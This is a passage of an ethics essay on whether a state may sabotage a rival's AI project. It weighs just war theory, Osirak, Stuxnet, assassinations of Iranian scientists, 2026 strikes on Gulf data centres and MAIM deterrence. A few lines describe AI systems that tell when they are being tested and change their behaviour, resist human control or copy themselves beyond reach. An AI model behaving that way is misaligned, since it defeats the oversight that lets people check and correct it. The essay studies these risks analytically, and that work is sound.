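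Nobody knows how real the danger is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. These judgements are about AI in general, but A has to show that B's project is dangerous, and it can't examine B's system. Even B might misjudge its system because, as Rendall and colleagues note, leading AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

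How probable a harm must be to justify sabotage by A depends on how bad the harm would be. We accept a small chance of a small harm, but taking even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone without asking them would be outrageous. Yet if that chance were enough to justify an attack, it might justify attacks on every leading AI project in the world, including A's. McMahan similarly argues that Iraq could have used most of the arguments for the 2003 invasion against the United States. A therefore has to choose a threshold that it would accept if B applied it.

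A's argument about waiting is stronger here than in the case of domination. Rendall and colleagues think that if an AI system were determined to resist human control, people could stop it only before it became superintelligent. A nuclear arsenal wouldn't deter an accident either. But it doesn't follow that A should attack as soon as B orders the chips, because a lot could happen before the last safe moment to attack, including B changing its mind. A may not be able to tell when that moment is, though.

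### The developer who thinks it is safe

The people running B's project probably don't think they are gambling with anybody's life. Farrell's *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* offers a principle that helps here. If someone knowingly and wrongfully forces another person to choose between harming him and being harmed herself, justice allows her to harm him, provided the harm is roughly proportional to the harm she avoids. This explains ordinary self-defence: somebody will be harmed, and it is fairer that it be the person who created the choice. Most people would accept the principle in the case of a mugger, though Farrell assumes it without arguing for it.

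It plainly applies to a director who knows his system may escape control and trains it anyway because he wants to be first. Farrell also assumes that raising someone's risk of wrongful harm is itself a way of harming them, so A wouldn't have to prove that a disaster was certain.

Suppose the director sincerely believes, on good evidence, that the system is safe, and has let independent experts check it. Even if he is mistaken, he hasn't knowingly forced a choice on anyone, and it is hard to call his conduct wrongful. Under Farrell's principle, A has no right to harm him. If A has to stop the project anyway, its justification would be like the one for quarantining the boy, and A would owe B compensation for the site.

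The most likely case is between these two. The director is sincere, but because he hasn't looked very hard. He skipped the tests that might have delayed him, and he dismisses the critics as cowards. An engineer who opens a bridge without calculating the load is to blame when it falls, however confident he was. The director is to blame in the same way, but Farrell's requirement that a person act "knowingly" seems to excuse him. McMahan's standard is better here, because a person can be morally responsible for a threat through carelessness. McMahan also holds that the less responsible people are, the less harm we may do to them. The careless director may therefore deserve to lose his machines without being liable to be killed.

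A can make the director's ignorance harder to excuse by giving him evidence of a fault. If B refuses to read it, B can no longer say that it had no idea. A has to provide evidence because, if it just announces that it considers the project dangerous, the director learns only that A is worried.

People in B can also bring suspicion on themselves. McMahan thinks that someone who makes a credible threat as a bluff bears most of the responsibility if his frightened victim attacks him. If B's president boasts that his new AI will overpower every other country, knowing that it can't, he is largely to blame if A believes him, but the cleaners at the data centre are not.

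Responsibility also varies within the project. The officials who ordered the run and the scientists who hid its faults are more responsible than a technician who replaces cooling pumps and has heard that everything is safe. Many people in B will have no responsibility. A therefore can't treat B as a single wrongdoer, and these differences in responsibility will affect which targets A may strike.

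Farrell argues that a threat can be justified even when carrying it out would be wrong. He imagines two people on a desert island. One justifiably threatens to kill the other to stop him from attacking. The other attacks anyway, fails, and then changes so completely that he will never attack anyone again. Farrell thinks it would be wrong to carry out the threat, because doing so would achieve nothing for the future. This is another reason for A's plan to give B a chance to stop the run and let inspectors in.

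But Farrell also thinks a warning can widen what a victim may do. In his example, the principle by itself would allow the victim to lock up her attacker for six months. But if she had threatened him with two years, the term needed to discourage another attack, and he ignored the threat, Farrell says she may lock him up for two years. A could use this argument to justify wrecking slightly more of the site than necessary, so that B believes its next threat. A couldn't use the argument against people who had done nothing wrong, since Farrell limits such threats to wrongdoers.

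### Last resort, proportionality and success

Even if B's leaders are reckless and liable, A still has to show that an attack is a last resort, that it would not do more harm than the danger warrants, and that it has a reasonable chance of working.

Walzer says that a state should prefer measures short of war whenever they seem likely to be about as effective, but that nobody can say in advance how long it must keep trying them. A could show B its evidence, propose inspections of both countries' sites, or offer to pause its own project if B pauses too. If A fears domination, it could ask B for the kind of reassurance Patell and Guest discuss. They think it would be hard to convince a government that was already sure its rival would gain overwhelming power. But most governments will be less sure than that, and a little reassurance might be enough to make them hold off.

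Sabotage is not a last resort if A has only made one offer that it knew B would refuse. But A doesn't have to keep negotiating until B's system is finished.

Whether an attack is proportionate depends partly on how many deaths it would be expected to prevent and cause. Suppose B's project has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that kills a billion people, and an attack would reduce this to 1.5%, because B would probably rebuild. The attack would then save five million lives on average. But if it also had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 500 million people, it would kill five million people on average, not counting anyone who died at the site. People who favour an attack often tell A only about the 2% chance and the billion deaths. A should compare the harm the attack would do with the part of the danger it would remove, not with the whole danger.

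The arithmetic also gives every death equal weight. McMahan would give extra weight to harm that A does to people who aren't liable, and nearly everyone who died in such a war would be innocent. So A would need considerably more than a small surplus of lives saved to justify the sabotage.

Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war than missiles are, but what A plans to do if it fails also matters. Renic's *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026) cites Daniel Brunstetter's view that limited force, such as a single raid or missile strike, should carry a presumption against escalation, so that it replaces a war rather than leading to one. This presumption is hard to reconcile with the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which each measure is backed by a more violent one. A could meet Brunstetter's standard only if it were prepared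 to stop when the milder measure failed.

To judge the prospect of success, A must decide what success would be. Renic gives the example of Libya, where nobody doubted in 2011 that NATO would win, but the country then collapsed. A's engineers might be just as sure that they can disable the site. If B responds by moving the project under a mountain and cancelling safety tests to make up for lost time, A will have disabled the site but made its problem worse. Renic also warns against trusting AI systems to calculate the odds, because wars depend on things that are hard to measure, such as will and luck.

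### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. The attack is the best-known case of a state destroying another state's technology because of what it might later produce.

McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that Israel was right to bomb Iraq's reactor. Iraq said it wanted the reactor for electricity, but it had enormous reserves of oil. After Iran failed to destroy the reactor in 1980, an official newspaper in Baghdad said it was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy" and not against Iran. Iraq had refused to sign the armistice agreements of 1949, so it was still formally at war with Israel. Once the reactor was running, bombing it would have released radioactive material, so Israel believed it was about to lose its only realistic chance to destroy it. Israel attacked on a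 Sunday, when most of the French engineers would be away. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician, although McMahan says there were no casualties.

The Security Council, including the United States, disagreed and unanimously condemned the raid on 19 June as a clear violation of the Charter. In the same resolution, Resolution 487, it said that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under international safeguards.

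A's case is weaker than Israel's in most respects. A isn't at war with B, and no newspaper in B has said that the system is meant for use against A. An innocent purpose is also far more plausible for an AI system than for a reactor in an oil state. A does have a similar argument about timing, because it may be unable to undo the damage once B has finished the system.

Historians disagree about whether the raid worked. Its defenders point out that Iraq lost its reactor and still had no bomb when it went to war with the United States and its allies in 1991. But after that war, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, another way to make a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011, using new Iraqi sources, that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a weapon but had no real weapons programme. In her view, the attack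 persuaded Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. Other critics say that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French staff and international inspectors would have made it hard to misuse. Defenders reply that Saddam wanted a bomb in any case and that the raid delayed him by years.

This is hard to settle, since nobody knows what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. We shouldn't blame Israel for results it couldn't have foreseen. But A has the example of Osirak, so it should expect that B may rebuild faster, in secret, and with more hatred of A than before.

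### Supreme emergency

If A can stop the project by wrecking empty buildings, it may not have to harm anyone who isn't liable. If it can't, it might appeal to supreme emergency, the exception that Finnis and his co-authors rejected. Walzer's example is Britain's decision to bomb German cities when it stood almost alone and had no other way to strike at Germany. He thinks a state may deliberately kill innocent people only if the danger is imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. By his account, the exception stopped applying long before the end of the war, once the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting too, so the later raids were wrong. He believes leaders who use the exception are guilty of killing the innocent even when it applies.

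Human extinction would certainly be horrifying enough for Walzer's exception. It also avoids a difficulty with his own example, in which Britain was killing other people's children to save its own community. If B's system threatened everyone, A would be trying to save B's children as well. McMahan, who doesn't rely on Walzer's exception, would let a state override the ban on deliberately attacking the innocent only if failing to do so would be disastrous from an impartial point of view. Extinction clearly would be. A can't say the same about domination, which might be terrible for A but welcome to most people in B.

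The other condition is much harder to meet. Experts disagree about whether a superintelligent system would endanger humanity at all, and a danger that might exist in ten years is not imminent. A would have a better claim if it learned that B's system was already improving itself and that the engineers had tried and failed to stop it. Yet by then the system might have copied itself elsewhere, and an emergency doesn't excuse killing that achieves nothing. A could use the exception only after there was clear evidence of disaster and before it was too late for anyone to prevent it, and there might be no time between the two.

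A may argue that the stakes are so high that a mere possibility should count. If it did, AI would make supreme emergency a permanent condition, as Walzer wrote that nuclear weapons had done. Every government in the race could claim, for as long as the race lasted, that it was entitled to kill innocent people in rival countries.

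## Attacking people and attacking compute

Even if A has a good enough reason to stop B's project, it still has to choose what to attack. Just war theory has separate rules for that choice and for the decision to use force. The main rule for choosing targets, discrimination, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and aim only at combatants and military targets. A country fighting for a just cause still breaks this rule if it shells a school.

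International law has the same rule. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, for example by firing on troops. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), leaves open whether the staff of a data centre that serves an army might also lose their protection. There are no hostilities at B's site. An engineer who trains an AI system in peacetime is a civilian, whatever the system may later do.

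### When a building is a military target

For objects, the test comes from Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. An object is a military objective, and so open to attack, only if it meets two conditions:

1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment.

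Every other object is civilian. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, applies the same test to them as customary law. "Use" means what an army does with the object now, and "purpose" means what the army is going to do with it. A speculative contribution is not enough. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the object as civilian.

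A missile strike on B's site would start an armed conflict, so these rules would apply from the first missile. If A strikes because it fears that B will lose control of its system, the site seems to fail the first condition, because an accident is not a contribution to B's military action. If A strikes because it fears domination, it can argue that the site's purpose is military. But the system doesn't exist yet, B may want it for medicine, and A would struggle to show that its fear was more than speculation. The law therefore probably forbids the strike, even if the danger would justify it morally. The drafters of the test had arms factories and railway bridges in mind rather than civilian machines that might endanger everyone by accident.

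In wartime, a site that trains AI could be a lawful target. The Intercept considers an Amazon data centre in Indiana whose 500,000 chips helped to train Claude, an AI system that the American military reportedly used to speed up air strikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar, told The Intercept that the data centre's status depends on how it is being used at the time of the attack, and that it could be a target if it is then training a system for use in military operations. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that past training is not enough to make a site a target.

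### Destroying a building with people in it

A may not want to hurt the technicians but still know that some of them will die. The doctrine of double effect says that it may be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to intend the same harm as an end or a means. Roughley's *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'* lists four conditions, taken from a Catholic encyclopedia. The act must be good or neutral in itself. The agent must only permit the bad effect, not want it, and must not use it as a means to the good effect. The good effect must be large enough to compensate for the bad one.

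Philosophers usually explain the doctrine by comparing two bombers. *Two Cheers for “Closeness”* (Neil Francis Delaney, 2006) describes a strategic bomber who destroys a weapons store, knowing that the blast will kill civilians nearby, and a terror bomber who kills the same number of civilians to demoralise the enemy. The terror bomber's plan depends on the deaths, but they don't help the strategic bomber achieve his aim.

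A looks like the strategic bomber, since it wants to break machines and gains nothing if technicians die. But the same reasoning can excuse too much. Jonathan Bennett argued that even the terror bomber doesn't need his victims to be dead, only to look dead until the enemy surrenders. Delaney has a good answer, which is that the bomber can't fake the deaths, so he makes people look dead by killing them.

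Mark Johnston describes a case that is harder to answer. An enemy sits in an impregnable fortress, watching screens that show only whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian areas. If they have, he will surrender. The attacker needs the explosions, but the deaths don't affect what the screens show. By the usual test the deaths are a side effect, yet hardly anyone would accept that the attacker didn't intend to kill.

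This is known as the problem of closeness. Philippa Foot thought that some effects are too close to what we do for us to intend one without the other. If two safe-crackers are trapped in a vault and a fat man is blocking their only supply of air, they can't say that they mean to cut him into pieces but not to kill him. Delaney defends Foot's idea, and suggests that a rational person who intends the act must also intend an effect that close to it. His defense is qualified because nobody has managed to make "closeness" precise. He also warns against deciding that an act is wrong and then classifying its effects as intended to get that result.

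Destroying a building is less closely connected to killing the people in it than cutting a man into pieces is to killing him. A building can burn down while it is empty, and A might want it to be empty. Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine gives a clearer test, which is whether the agent deliberately involves the victims because their involvement is useful to him. Johnston's attacker chooses populated areas because they are populated. A gets no use out of the technicians' presence, so it can intend to destroy the building without intending their deaths. But if A attacks during the day shift in the hope of killing B's best engineers, it does intend their deaths.

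Roughley thinks the doctrine fails even when the intentions are clear. His example is Gill, who drinks a lot of gin to get drunk and knows that she will probably have a hangover. She doesn't aim at the hangover, but she chooses it along with getting drunk. Roughley judges agents by how likely they think the harm is and what their attitude to it shows about them. On this view, if A is almost certain that forty technicians will die, it is responsible for those deaths even if they don't help it achieve its goal.

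Those who accept double effect also think that side effects matter morally. Walzer requires attackers to avoid aiming at civilians, to try to keep civilian deaths down, and to accept some risk or loss to themselves in doing so. One of his examples is the Allies' sabotage of a plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway, that made heavy water for German nuclear research during the Second World War. The Allies sent commandos instead of bombers, to spare the Norwegians. More than thirty of the attackers died as a result of the first raid, but in February 1943 a second party wrecked the equipment without killing anyone. American aircraft bombed the plant later that year and killed about twenty civilians.

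B's site is never empty, so A would have to warn the technicians to leave, even though the warning would also give B time to save some of its work. If A won't give up any of its advantage to keep the technicians alive, its regret about their deaths counts for little.

### Four ways to stop a project

Writers on sabotage tend to rank attacks by how likely they are to start a war. The attacks look somewhat different when judged by who gets hurt.

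| Attack | Who is harmed | Means or side effect | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting a training run | Developers and investors; users, if B releases the faulty system | The lost work is the means; harm to users is a side effect | Mostly, if B notices and has saved earlier versions |
| Disabling the power supply | The project; also homes and hospitals on the same grid | The loss of computing is the means; harm to other customers is a side effect | Power comes back, but people who died without it do not |
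| Striking a staffed data centre | Technicians, neighbours, and customers of other services there | The destruction is the means; deaths are a side effect, unless A wants the staff dead | B can replace the building but not the people |
| Killing leading researchers | The researchers, their families and bystanders | The deaths are the means | No |

A may be wrong about the danger, so it matters a great deal whether the harm can be reversed. If B's project turns out to have been harmless, A can pay for the chips it ruined, but it can't bring back the researchers it killed.

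Corrupting a training run usually does the least harm, but A has to be sure that the run fails visibly. If B ends up with a system that seems to work and then gives bad advice in a hospital, A's sabotage will harm patients. It would also be absurd for a state that fears loss of control to make a powerful system less predictable.

Attacking a data center's power supply can seriously harm civilians. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports an estimate that the Indiana site draws 751 megawatts, enough for a large city. If A cuts a line that serves only the site, it may harm nobody, but an attack on a regional power station could also cut off civilians. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition bombed Iraq's electricity system. Water pumps and sewage plants stopped working and disease spread, although estimates of the deaths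 vary widely. Walzer objected that civilians need power and water as well as soldiers, just as both need food.

### The munitions worker and the researcher

Double effect can't excuse killing researchers, because killing them is how A would deprive B of their knowledge. This is true even if A would be just as happy for them to retire, much as a terror bomber who only needs people to look dead still makes them look dead by killing them. To defend the attack, A has to argue that the researchers are legitimate targets.

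Someone who wants to attack the people working on a rival AI project may compare them to workers in an arms factory. Walzer thinks an army at war may attack munitions workers in their factory because they make what soldiers need to fight. It may not attack people who make soldiers' food, because soldiers have to eat whether or not they are fighting. It also may not deliberately attack munitions workers once they have gone home.

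The political philosopher Cécile Fabre doubts that the difference between supplying guns and supplying food can determine who is liable to attack. An army without rations is as helpless as one without ammunition, so if people become liable by contributing to unjust killing, those who supply the rations contribute too. It doesn't follow that armies may bomb farmers, because liability also depends on how much each person contributes and how responsible they are for the result, and most workers on any production line contribute very little.

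Walzer's distinction fits AI research badly. A shell has one use, but a general AI system may help to plan an attack, mark homework and design drugs. Someone who improves the system improves it for all of these uses, so they are more like an engineer at a power station than a worker filling shells. Walzer was also writing about wartime, when soldiers are already using what the factory makes, whereas B's soldiers aren't using the system to kill anyone.

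Fabre's considerations count most against any leading scientists who hid the project's dangers. But even they could be liable to lose their jobs or liberty without being liable to be killed.

Lawyers are reluctant to make scientists an exception to the rule against attacking civilians. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the laws of war, published guidance on direct participation in hostilities that generally treats weapons research as too indirect for a civilian to lose protection from attack. Some of the experts it consulted doubted whether this should apply in extreme cases, such as the scientists who worked on nuclear weapons during the Second World War. But those scientists were working for countries already at war.

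Tamar Meisels, a political theorist at Tel Aviv University, is more willing to allow such killings. In an article about nuclear scientists, she argues that killing people who are building nuclear weapons for an aggressive regime can be permissible in rare circumstances, because they aren't mere bystanders and killing a few of them may prevent a war that would kill many more people. Her argument has some force. If A had to choose between shooting five researchers and bombing a building with two hundred people in it, the shooting would at least kill fewer people, and those with more responsibility.

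But A would rarely have only those two options, since it might be able to damage the machines instead. The comparison with nuclear scientists is also weak. Someone who designs a warhead knows he is making a weapon, while an AI researcher may think he is making an assistant. Many people in the field can do similar work, so killing five of them might not delay B for long. If A hoped the killings would frighten the others into resigning, it would be using the deaths as a terror bomber does.

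### Iran's scientists and Stuxnet

Iran's nuclear programme has suffered both kinds of attack. Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four scientists linked to it. The attacks also wounded two of the scientists' wives and killed one man's driver. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the founder of Iran's nuclear weapons work. Iran blamed Israel for these killings. In June 2025, at the start of a twelve-day war, Israel openly killed at least nine more scientists, some of them at home with their families. One was Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived an assassination attempt in 2010.

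Stuxnet was a malicious computer program, discovered in 2010, that damaged about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. American officials later told reporters that the United States and Israel had built it together, though neither government has admitted this. It caused no known deaths. It also spread to computers in other countries, mostly without harming them, so even a careful attack on machines can reach people who have nothing to do with the target.

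Neither method ended the programme, and Iran replaced the centrifuges within months. But if Iran had been telling the truth about its peaceful intentions, the assassins would have wrongly killed people who could never be compensated, a worse mistake than wrongly destroying some machines with Stuxnet. The American government also seems to have seen a difference, since the White House condemned the killing of the fourth scientist in 2012 and denied any involvement.

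Covert sabotage can wrong people even when nobody is hurt. Hendrycks and colleagues mention rival states extorting insiders. Suppose A's agents tell one of B's engineers that his parents, who live in A, will suffer unless he helps. He must betray his colleagues or abandon his family. A is deliberately using him, which Quinn's test condemns, and he may spend his life in prison if B catches him. Once a training run fails for no obvious reason, B may also suspect every engineer with relatives in A, including those who have done nothing. Sabotaging a training run could therefore wrong people more seriously than destroying an empty building.

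### The attacks in the Gulf

The best evidence of how a physical attack on compute affects civilians comes from Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war against Iran. Drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third site, in Bahrain, the same morning.

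Some sources give other dates. The Intercept puts the strikes three days after the war began, and DIGITIMES dates the first of them to 8 March. Moffet and Travers write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that reports of the strikes appeared on 3 March, which may explain part of the confusion. The earliest date has the most support, including from UNIDIR and from Klonowska and Schmitt.

None of these accounts mentions a death at the sites, but people lost the services that ran there. Customers in the UAE couldn't use some banking and food delivery apps, and the Asia Society reports that business software failed across the region. Amazon told its customers to copy their data to other regions. Later in March it reported another disruption in Bahrain, according to Egypt Independent. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, says the company expected full restoration to take months. *The UAE is splitting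 up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) found services from the Emirati sites still disrupted in September. The full damage may never be clear, since DW reports evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the effects of Iran's drones.

The United States and Israel also bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, according to Moffet and Travers. Another strike hit the digital security centre of Sepah Bank, which the attackers accused of having ties to the Iranian military.

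RUSI suggests three reasons why Iran might have chosen Amazon's buildings: to harm American companies and the Gulf states that had courted them, to hinder enemy forces or learn something about their systems, and to disrupt daily life so that ordinary people felt the war. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether any army was using the sites. If Iran was aiming at disruption, it intended the trouble caused to people who couldn't pay for their shopping, though this was a small harm by the standards of war.

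Iran's Revolutionary Guard then threatened Stargate UAE, a huge data centre complex under construction near Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and other companies, in a video of 3 April. IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* reports that a military spokesman promised the "complete and utter annihilation" of such sites if the United States attacked Iran's power plants. Iran did not carry out a strike on Stargate.

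Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, has since repeated and broadened the threat. He did so in an October interview presented in *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV. In late November he told CNN that attacks on data centres in the region could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He added that no American family's savings would escape. Stephen N R points out in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Rezaei gave no evidence that Iran could do damage on that scale.

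These threats against compute are conditional on an attack on Iran, not on what anyone is training. The threatened harm is supposed to work by making American families poorer, so this is a threat of punishment that uses civilians' losses as the means. Unlike A, Iran can say that it would be responding to an attack. But A's threat compares well with Iran's in another respect, as long as A would be satisfied if the training stopped and nobody lost anything else.

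### The lawyers' disagreement

Moffet and Travers, legal scholars in Belfast, think Iran's strikes were probably war crimes. They see no sign that the American or Israeli military was using the buildings or was going to. Even if either military was using them, a drone can't pick out the military servers in a building full of civilian ones, so they think an attack on a shared site may well be indiscriminate.

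Klonowska and Schmitt are more cautious. They say the strikes were illegal if no army was using the sites and none was almost certain to. They also note that, according to Iranian state television, Iran attacked to identify what the centres did for its enemies, although an attacker has to find that out before attacking. They think American forces are unlikely to have kept their most sensitive work there, because American rules normally require contractors to store government data in the United States or on its bases. But an army may want computers close to the fighting to run AI quickly. If American forces were using the buildings this way, Iran could lawfully have treated the buildings as military objectives, though it would still have had to limit the harm to civilians. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) also finds too little public evidence to establish military use.

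SMEX would prefer a simpler rule, that data centres should not be lawful targets. It would be easy to follow and would protect many people. But an army could then shelter its targeting software in any data centre, and its enemies would probably not respect the rule for long.

Lawyers also disagree about dual-use objects, which serve both military and civilian purposes. Klonowska and Schmitt attribute to the United States and Israel the view that once part of a building makes it a military objective, the attacker needn't count the loss of the civilian servers inside. The ICRC thinks the attacker must count them. Both sides count deaths and injuries elsewhere, for example if a hospital loses a system its patients depend on, but neither counts mere inconvenience. The ICRC's view is morally better, because a clinic's records matter just as much when an army is renting the next server, and the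 clinic may not know that the army is there.

### Shared facilities

A would face this problem if B trained its system in a complex that also served the public. A fire at one data centre in Strasbourg in 2021 took 3.6 million web pages offline. Outsiders can't easily find out who depends on a site, and León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer in The Hague, told The Intercept that even the provider may not know. A would therefore be guessing if it claimed its attack was proportionate. Companies can also move work between sites, so A's missiles might destroy a hospital's records after B's training run had been moved elsewhere.

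The ICRC holds that an attacker must look for a more precise method. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that the attacker might use a cyber operation to cut off the military users and leave the rest of the building alone. The same argument gives A a strong reason to interfere with the training run, if it can, before considering a strike.

B also has duties, because states must take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from attacks. Moffet and Travers think this requires states to keep military computing in separate buildings, just as they shouldn't put a munitions factory in a residential area. If B deliberately hides its project among hospital servers, it is using patients as a shield and deserves much of the blame for what happens to them. But the patients didn't choose this, so A must still give their lives full weight.

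The site may be outside B. UNIDIR notes that armed forces can rely on data centres in neutral countries, which could spread a war far beyond the states fighting it. The buildings Iran damaged belonged to an American company but stood in the UAE and Bahrain. If B trains its system in a third country, A's missiles would land among people whose government may have done no more than lease out the land.

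### Data centres in the desert

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites, but Stargate UAE shows that distance from a city doesn't help much if the site is next to a military target. The original plan was for a single campus covering ten square miles of desert. The site lies next to Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed, and Iran's video included a map that showed the two side by side.

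Stan describes a Reuters report, based on six unnamed sources, that the UAE now plans to replace the campus with a network of smaller sites across the country. It may put some of them underground, surround them with air defences and build the most sensitive military facilities inside mountains. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the plan. Doing the same would protect B's machines but might not make its people safer, because some of the smaller sites could be closer to towns and A would need more force to destroy a bunker than a warehouse.

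Building data centres in remote places protects the neighbours, but not the staff or distant customers who rely on services that run there, such as banking. Remote siting therefore works best for sites that only train AI systems. Training can take place almost anywhere, while many services have to run close to their users to avoid delays. If B trained its systems in the desert, with a separate power supply, and ran its public services elsewhere, A could stop the training without disrupting a hospital.

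Some people already live in remote places, however. According to The Intercept, the United States put many of its nuclear missiles in the thinly populated Upper Midwest, which people called a "nuclear sponge" because the missiles would draw Soviet warheads away from the cities. Fewer people would die in an attack there, but the residents bear a greater risk for the sake of others, perhaps without having been asked. B could avoid this only by building where nobody lives nearby and housing its staff well away from the machines.

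B may also, understandably, refuse to move its project to an empty desert. The move would protect B's citizens if A attacked, but it would remove one of A's strongest moral reasons not to attack. B would have more reason to agree if A accepted limits in return, such as a promise to warn the staff and never to attack the researchers.

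## Whether the threat would deter

Every defence of A's threat assumes that it makes B more likely to stop. If B would carry on anyway, A has frightened B's people for nothing and must either attack or reveal that it was bluffing. Strategists have argued since 2025 about whether such a threat would work, partly by comparing the AI race to simple games.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) introduces the race through the prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment from the 1950s. The police hold two accomplices in separate cells. Each can inform on the other or keep quiet, and each will get a shorter sentence by informing, whatever the other does. So both inform, and both spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet.

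Suppose A and B must each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. The invented numbers below show how good each result would be for B.

| What B does | If A holds back | If A races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Races, with no fear of sabotage | 4 | 2 |
| Races, certain that A will wreck the project | 0 | 0 |

Without the threat, B does better by racing, whether or not A races. A is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. If B is certain that A will wreck its project if it races, B would get nothing by racing, so it does better by holding back, whether or not A races.

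Both sides must be able to make the threat, however. If only A can make it, A does best by scaring B out of the race and then winning it. If both can make it and both hold back, neither can gain by changing course alone, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* denies that MAIM has such an equilibrium and argues that its uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. The first claim is too strong, since the table has an equilibrium, but that equilibrium depends on what each side believes about sabotage.

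The threat can deter B even if sabotage might fail. If A holds back and sabotage has a probability *p* of succeeding, racing is worth 4(1 − *p*) to B on average, so B should hold back if *p* is above 25%. But if B thinks that winning is worth 40 rather than 4, *p* has to be above 92.5%. If B suspects that A is racing in secret, holding back is worth only 1, and with the original numbers *p* has to be above 50%.

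Some people would reject the numbers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because it makes war between great powers and loss of control more likely. If they are right, winning may be worth less to B than mutual restraint. B would then want to hold back if it trusted A to do the same, and reassurance might do more good than threats.

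### Chicken, and threats that leave something to chance

Once B has crossed the red line, the dispute is more like a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Bertrand Russell made this comparison in 1959 to criticise brinkmanship, which means pushing a dispute towards war in the hope that the other side will give way. In chicken, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, B's best choice depends on A's, because the worst result for both drivers is that neither swerves. If B is sure that A will attack, B should stop, but if A is sure that B would retaliate with nuclear weapons, A should leave the site alone.

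A state can try to win a standoff by visibly committing itself not to back down, as a driver in a game of chicken might throw out his steering wheel, but its rival can do the same. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe how, if China threatened sabotage, the United States might promise massive retaliation, protect its AI projects and make their progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a MAIM standoff without agreed rules.

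In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that a state can use the risk of a war it would be mad to start by making a "threat that leaves something to chance". The state threatens to do something that might lead to war, in a way that neither side fully controls. He later imagined two mountaineers tied together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, until the other gives in.

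A's threat to attack B's site works partly because B knows that a cyberattack could lead to war, even if A would not want one under any circumstances. The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* lets A increase that risk step by step. But the risk is real, and it accumulates over repeated confrontations. If each confrontation carried a 2% chance of war, the chance of at least one war in twenty confrontations would be about one in three.

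### The argument for MAIM

The case that MAIM would deter rests on three premises:

1. Rivals can see that a state is running a dangerous AI project.
2. They can disable the project before it finishes.
3. The state will believe that they would do so, and will stop because of it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, divides these into smaller requirements in *Refining MAIM* (2025). B must be unable to get the dangerous system without crossing the red line, and A must be able to monitor the line and explain it to B. B must believe that A is able and willing to attack. B must also stand to lose more than it hopes to gain, and its leaders must actually weigh the two. MIRI agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states won't just watch a rival build superintelligence, but it doubts that MAIM as proposed meets these conditions.

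### Where to draw the line

The main red line that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends this choice on the grounds that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were building the next generation by themselves.

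MIRI thinks this line comes too late. B would already have systems that could do the research, and might quickly turn them into something decisive, such as a cyberweapon that could disable A's nuclear arsenal. B could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Its AI systems might do a tenth of its research in the first year, a quarter in the second and half in the third, with a human still approving every result, so A would have no obvious day on which to act.

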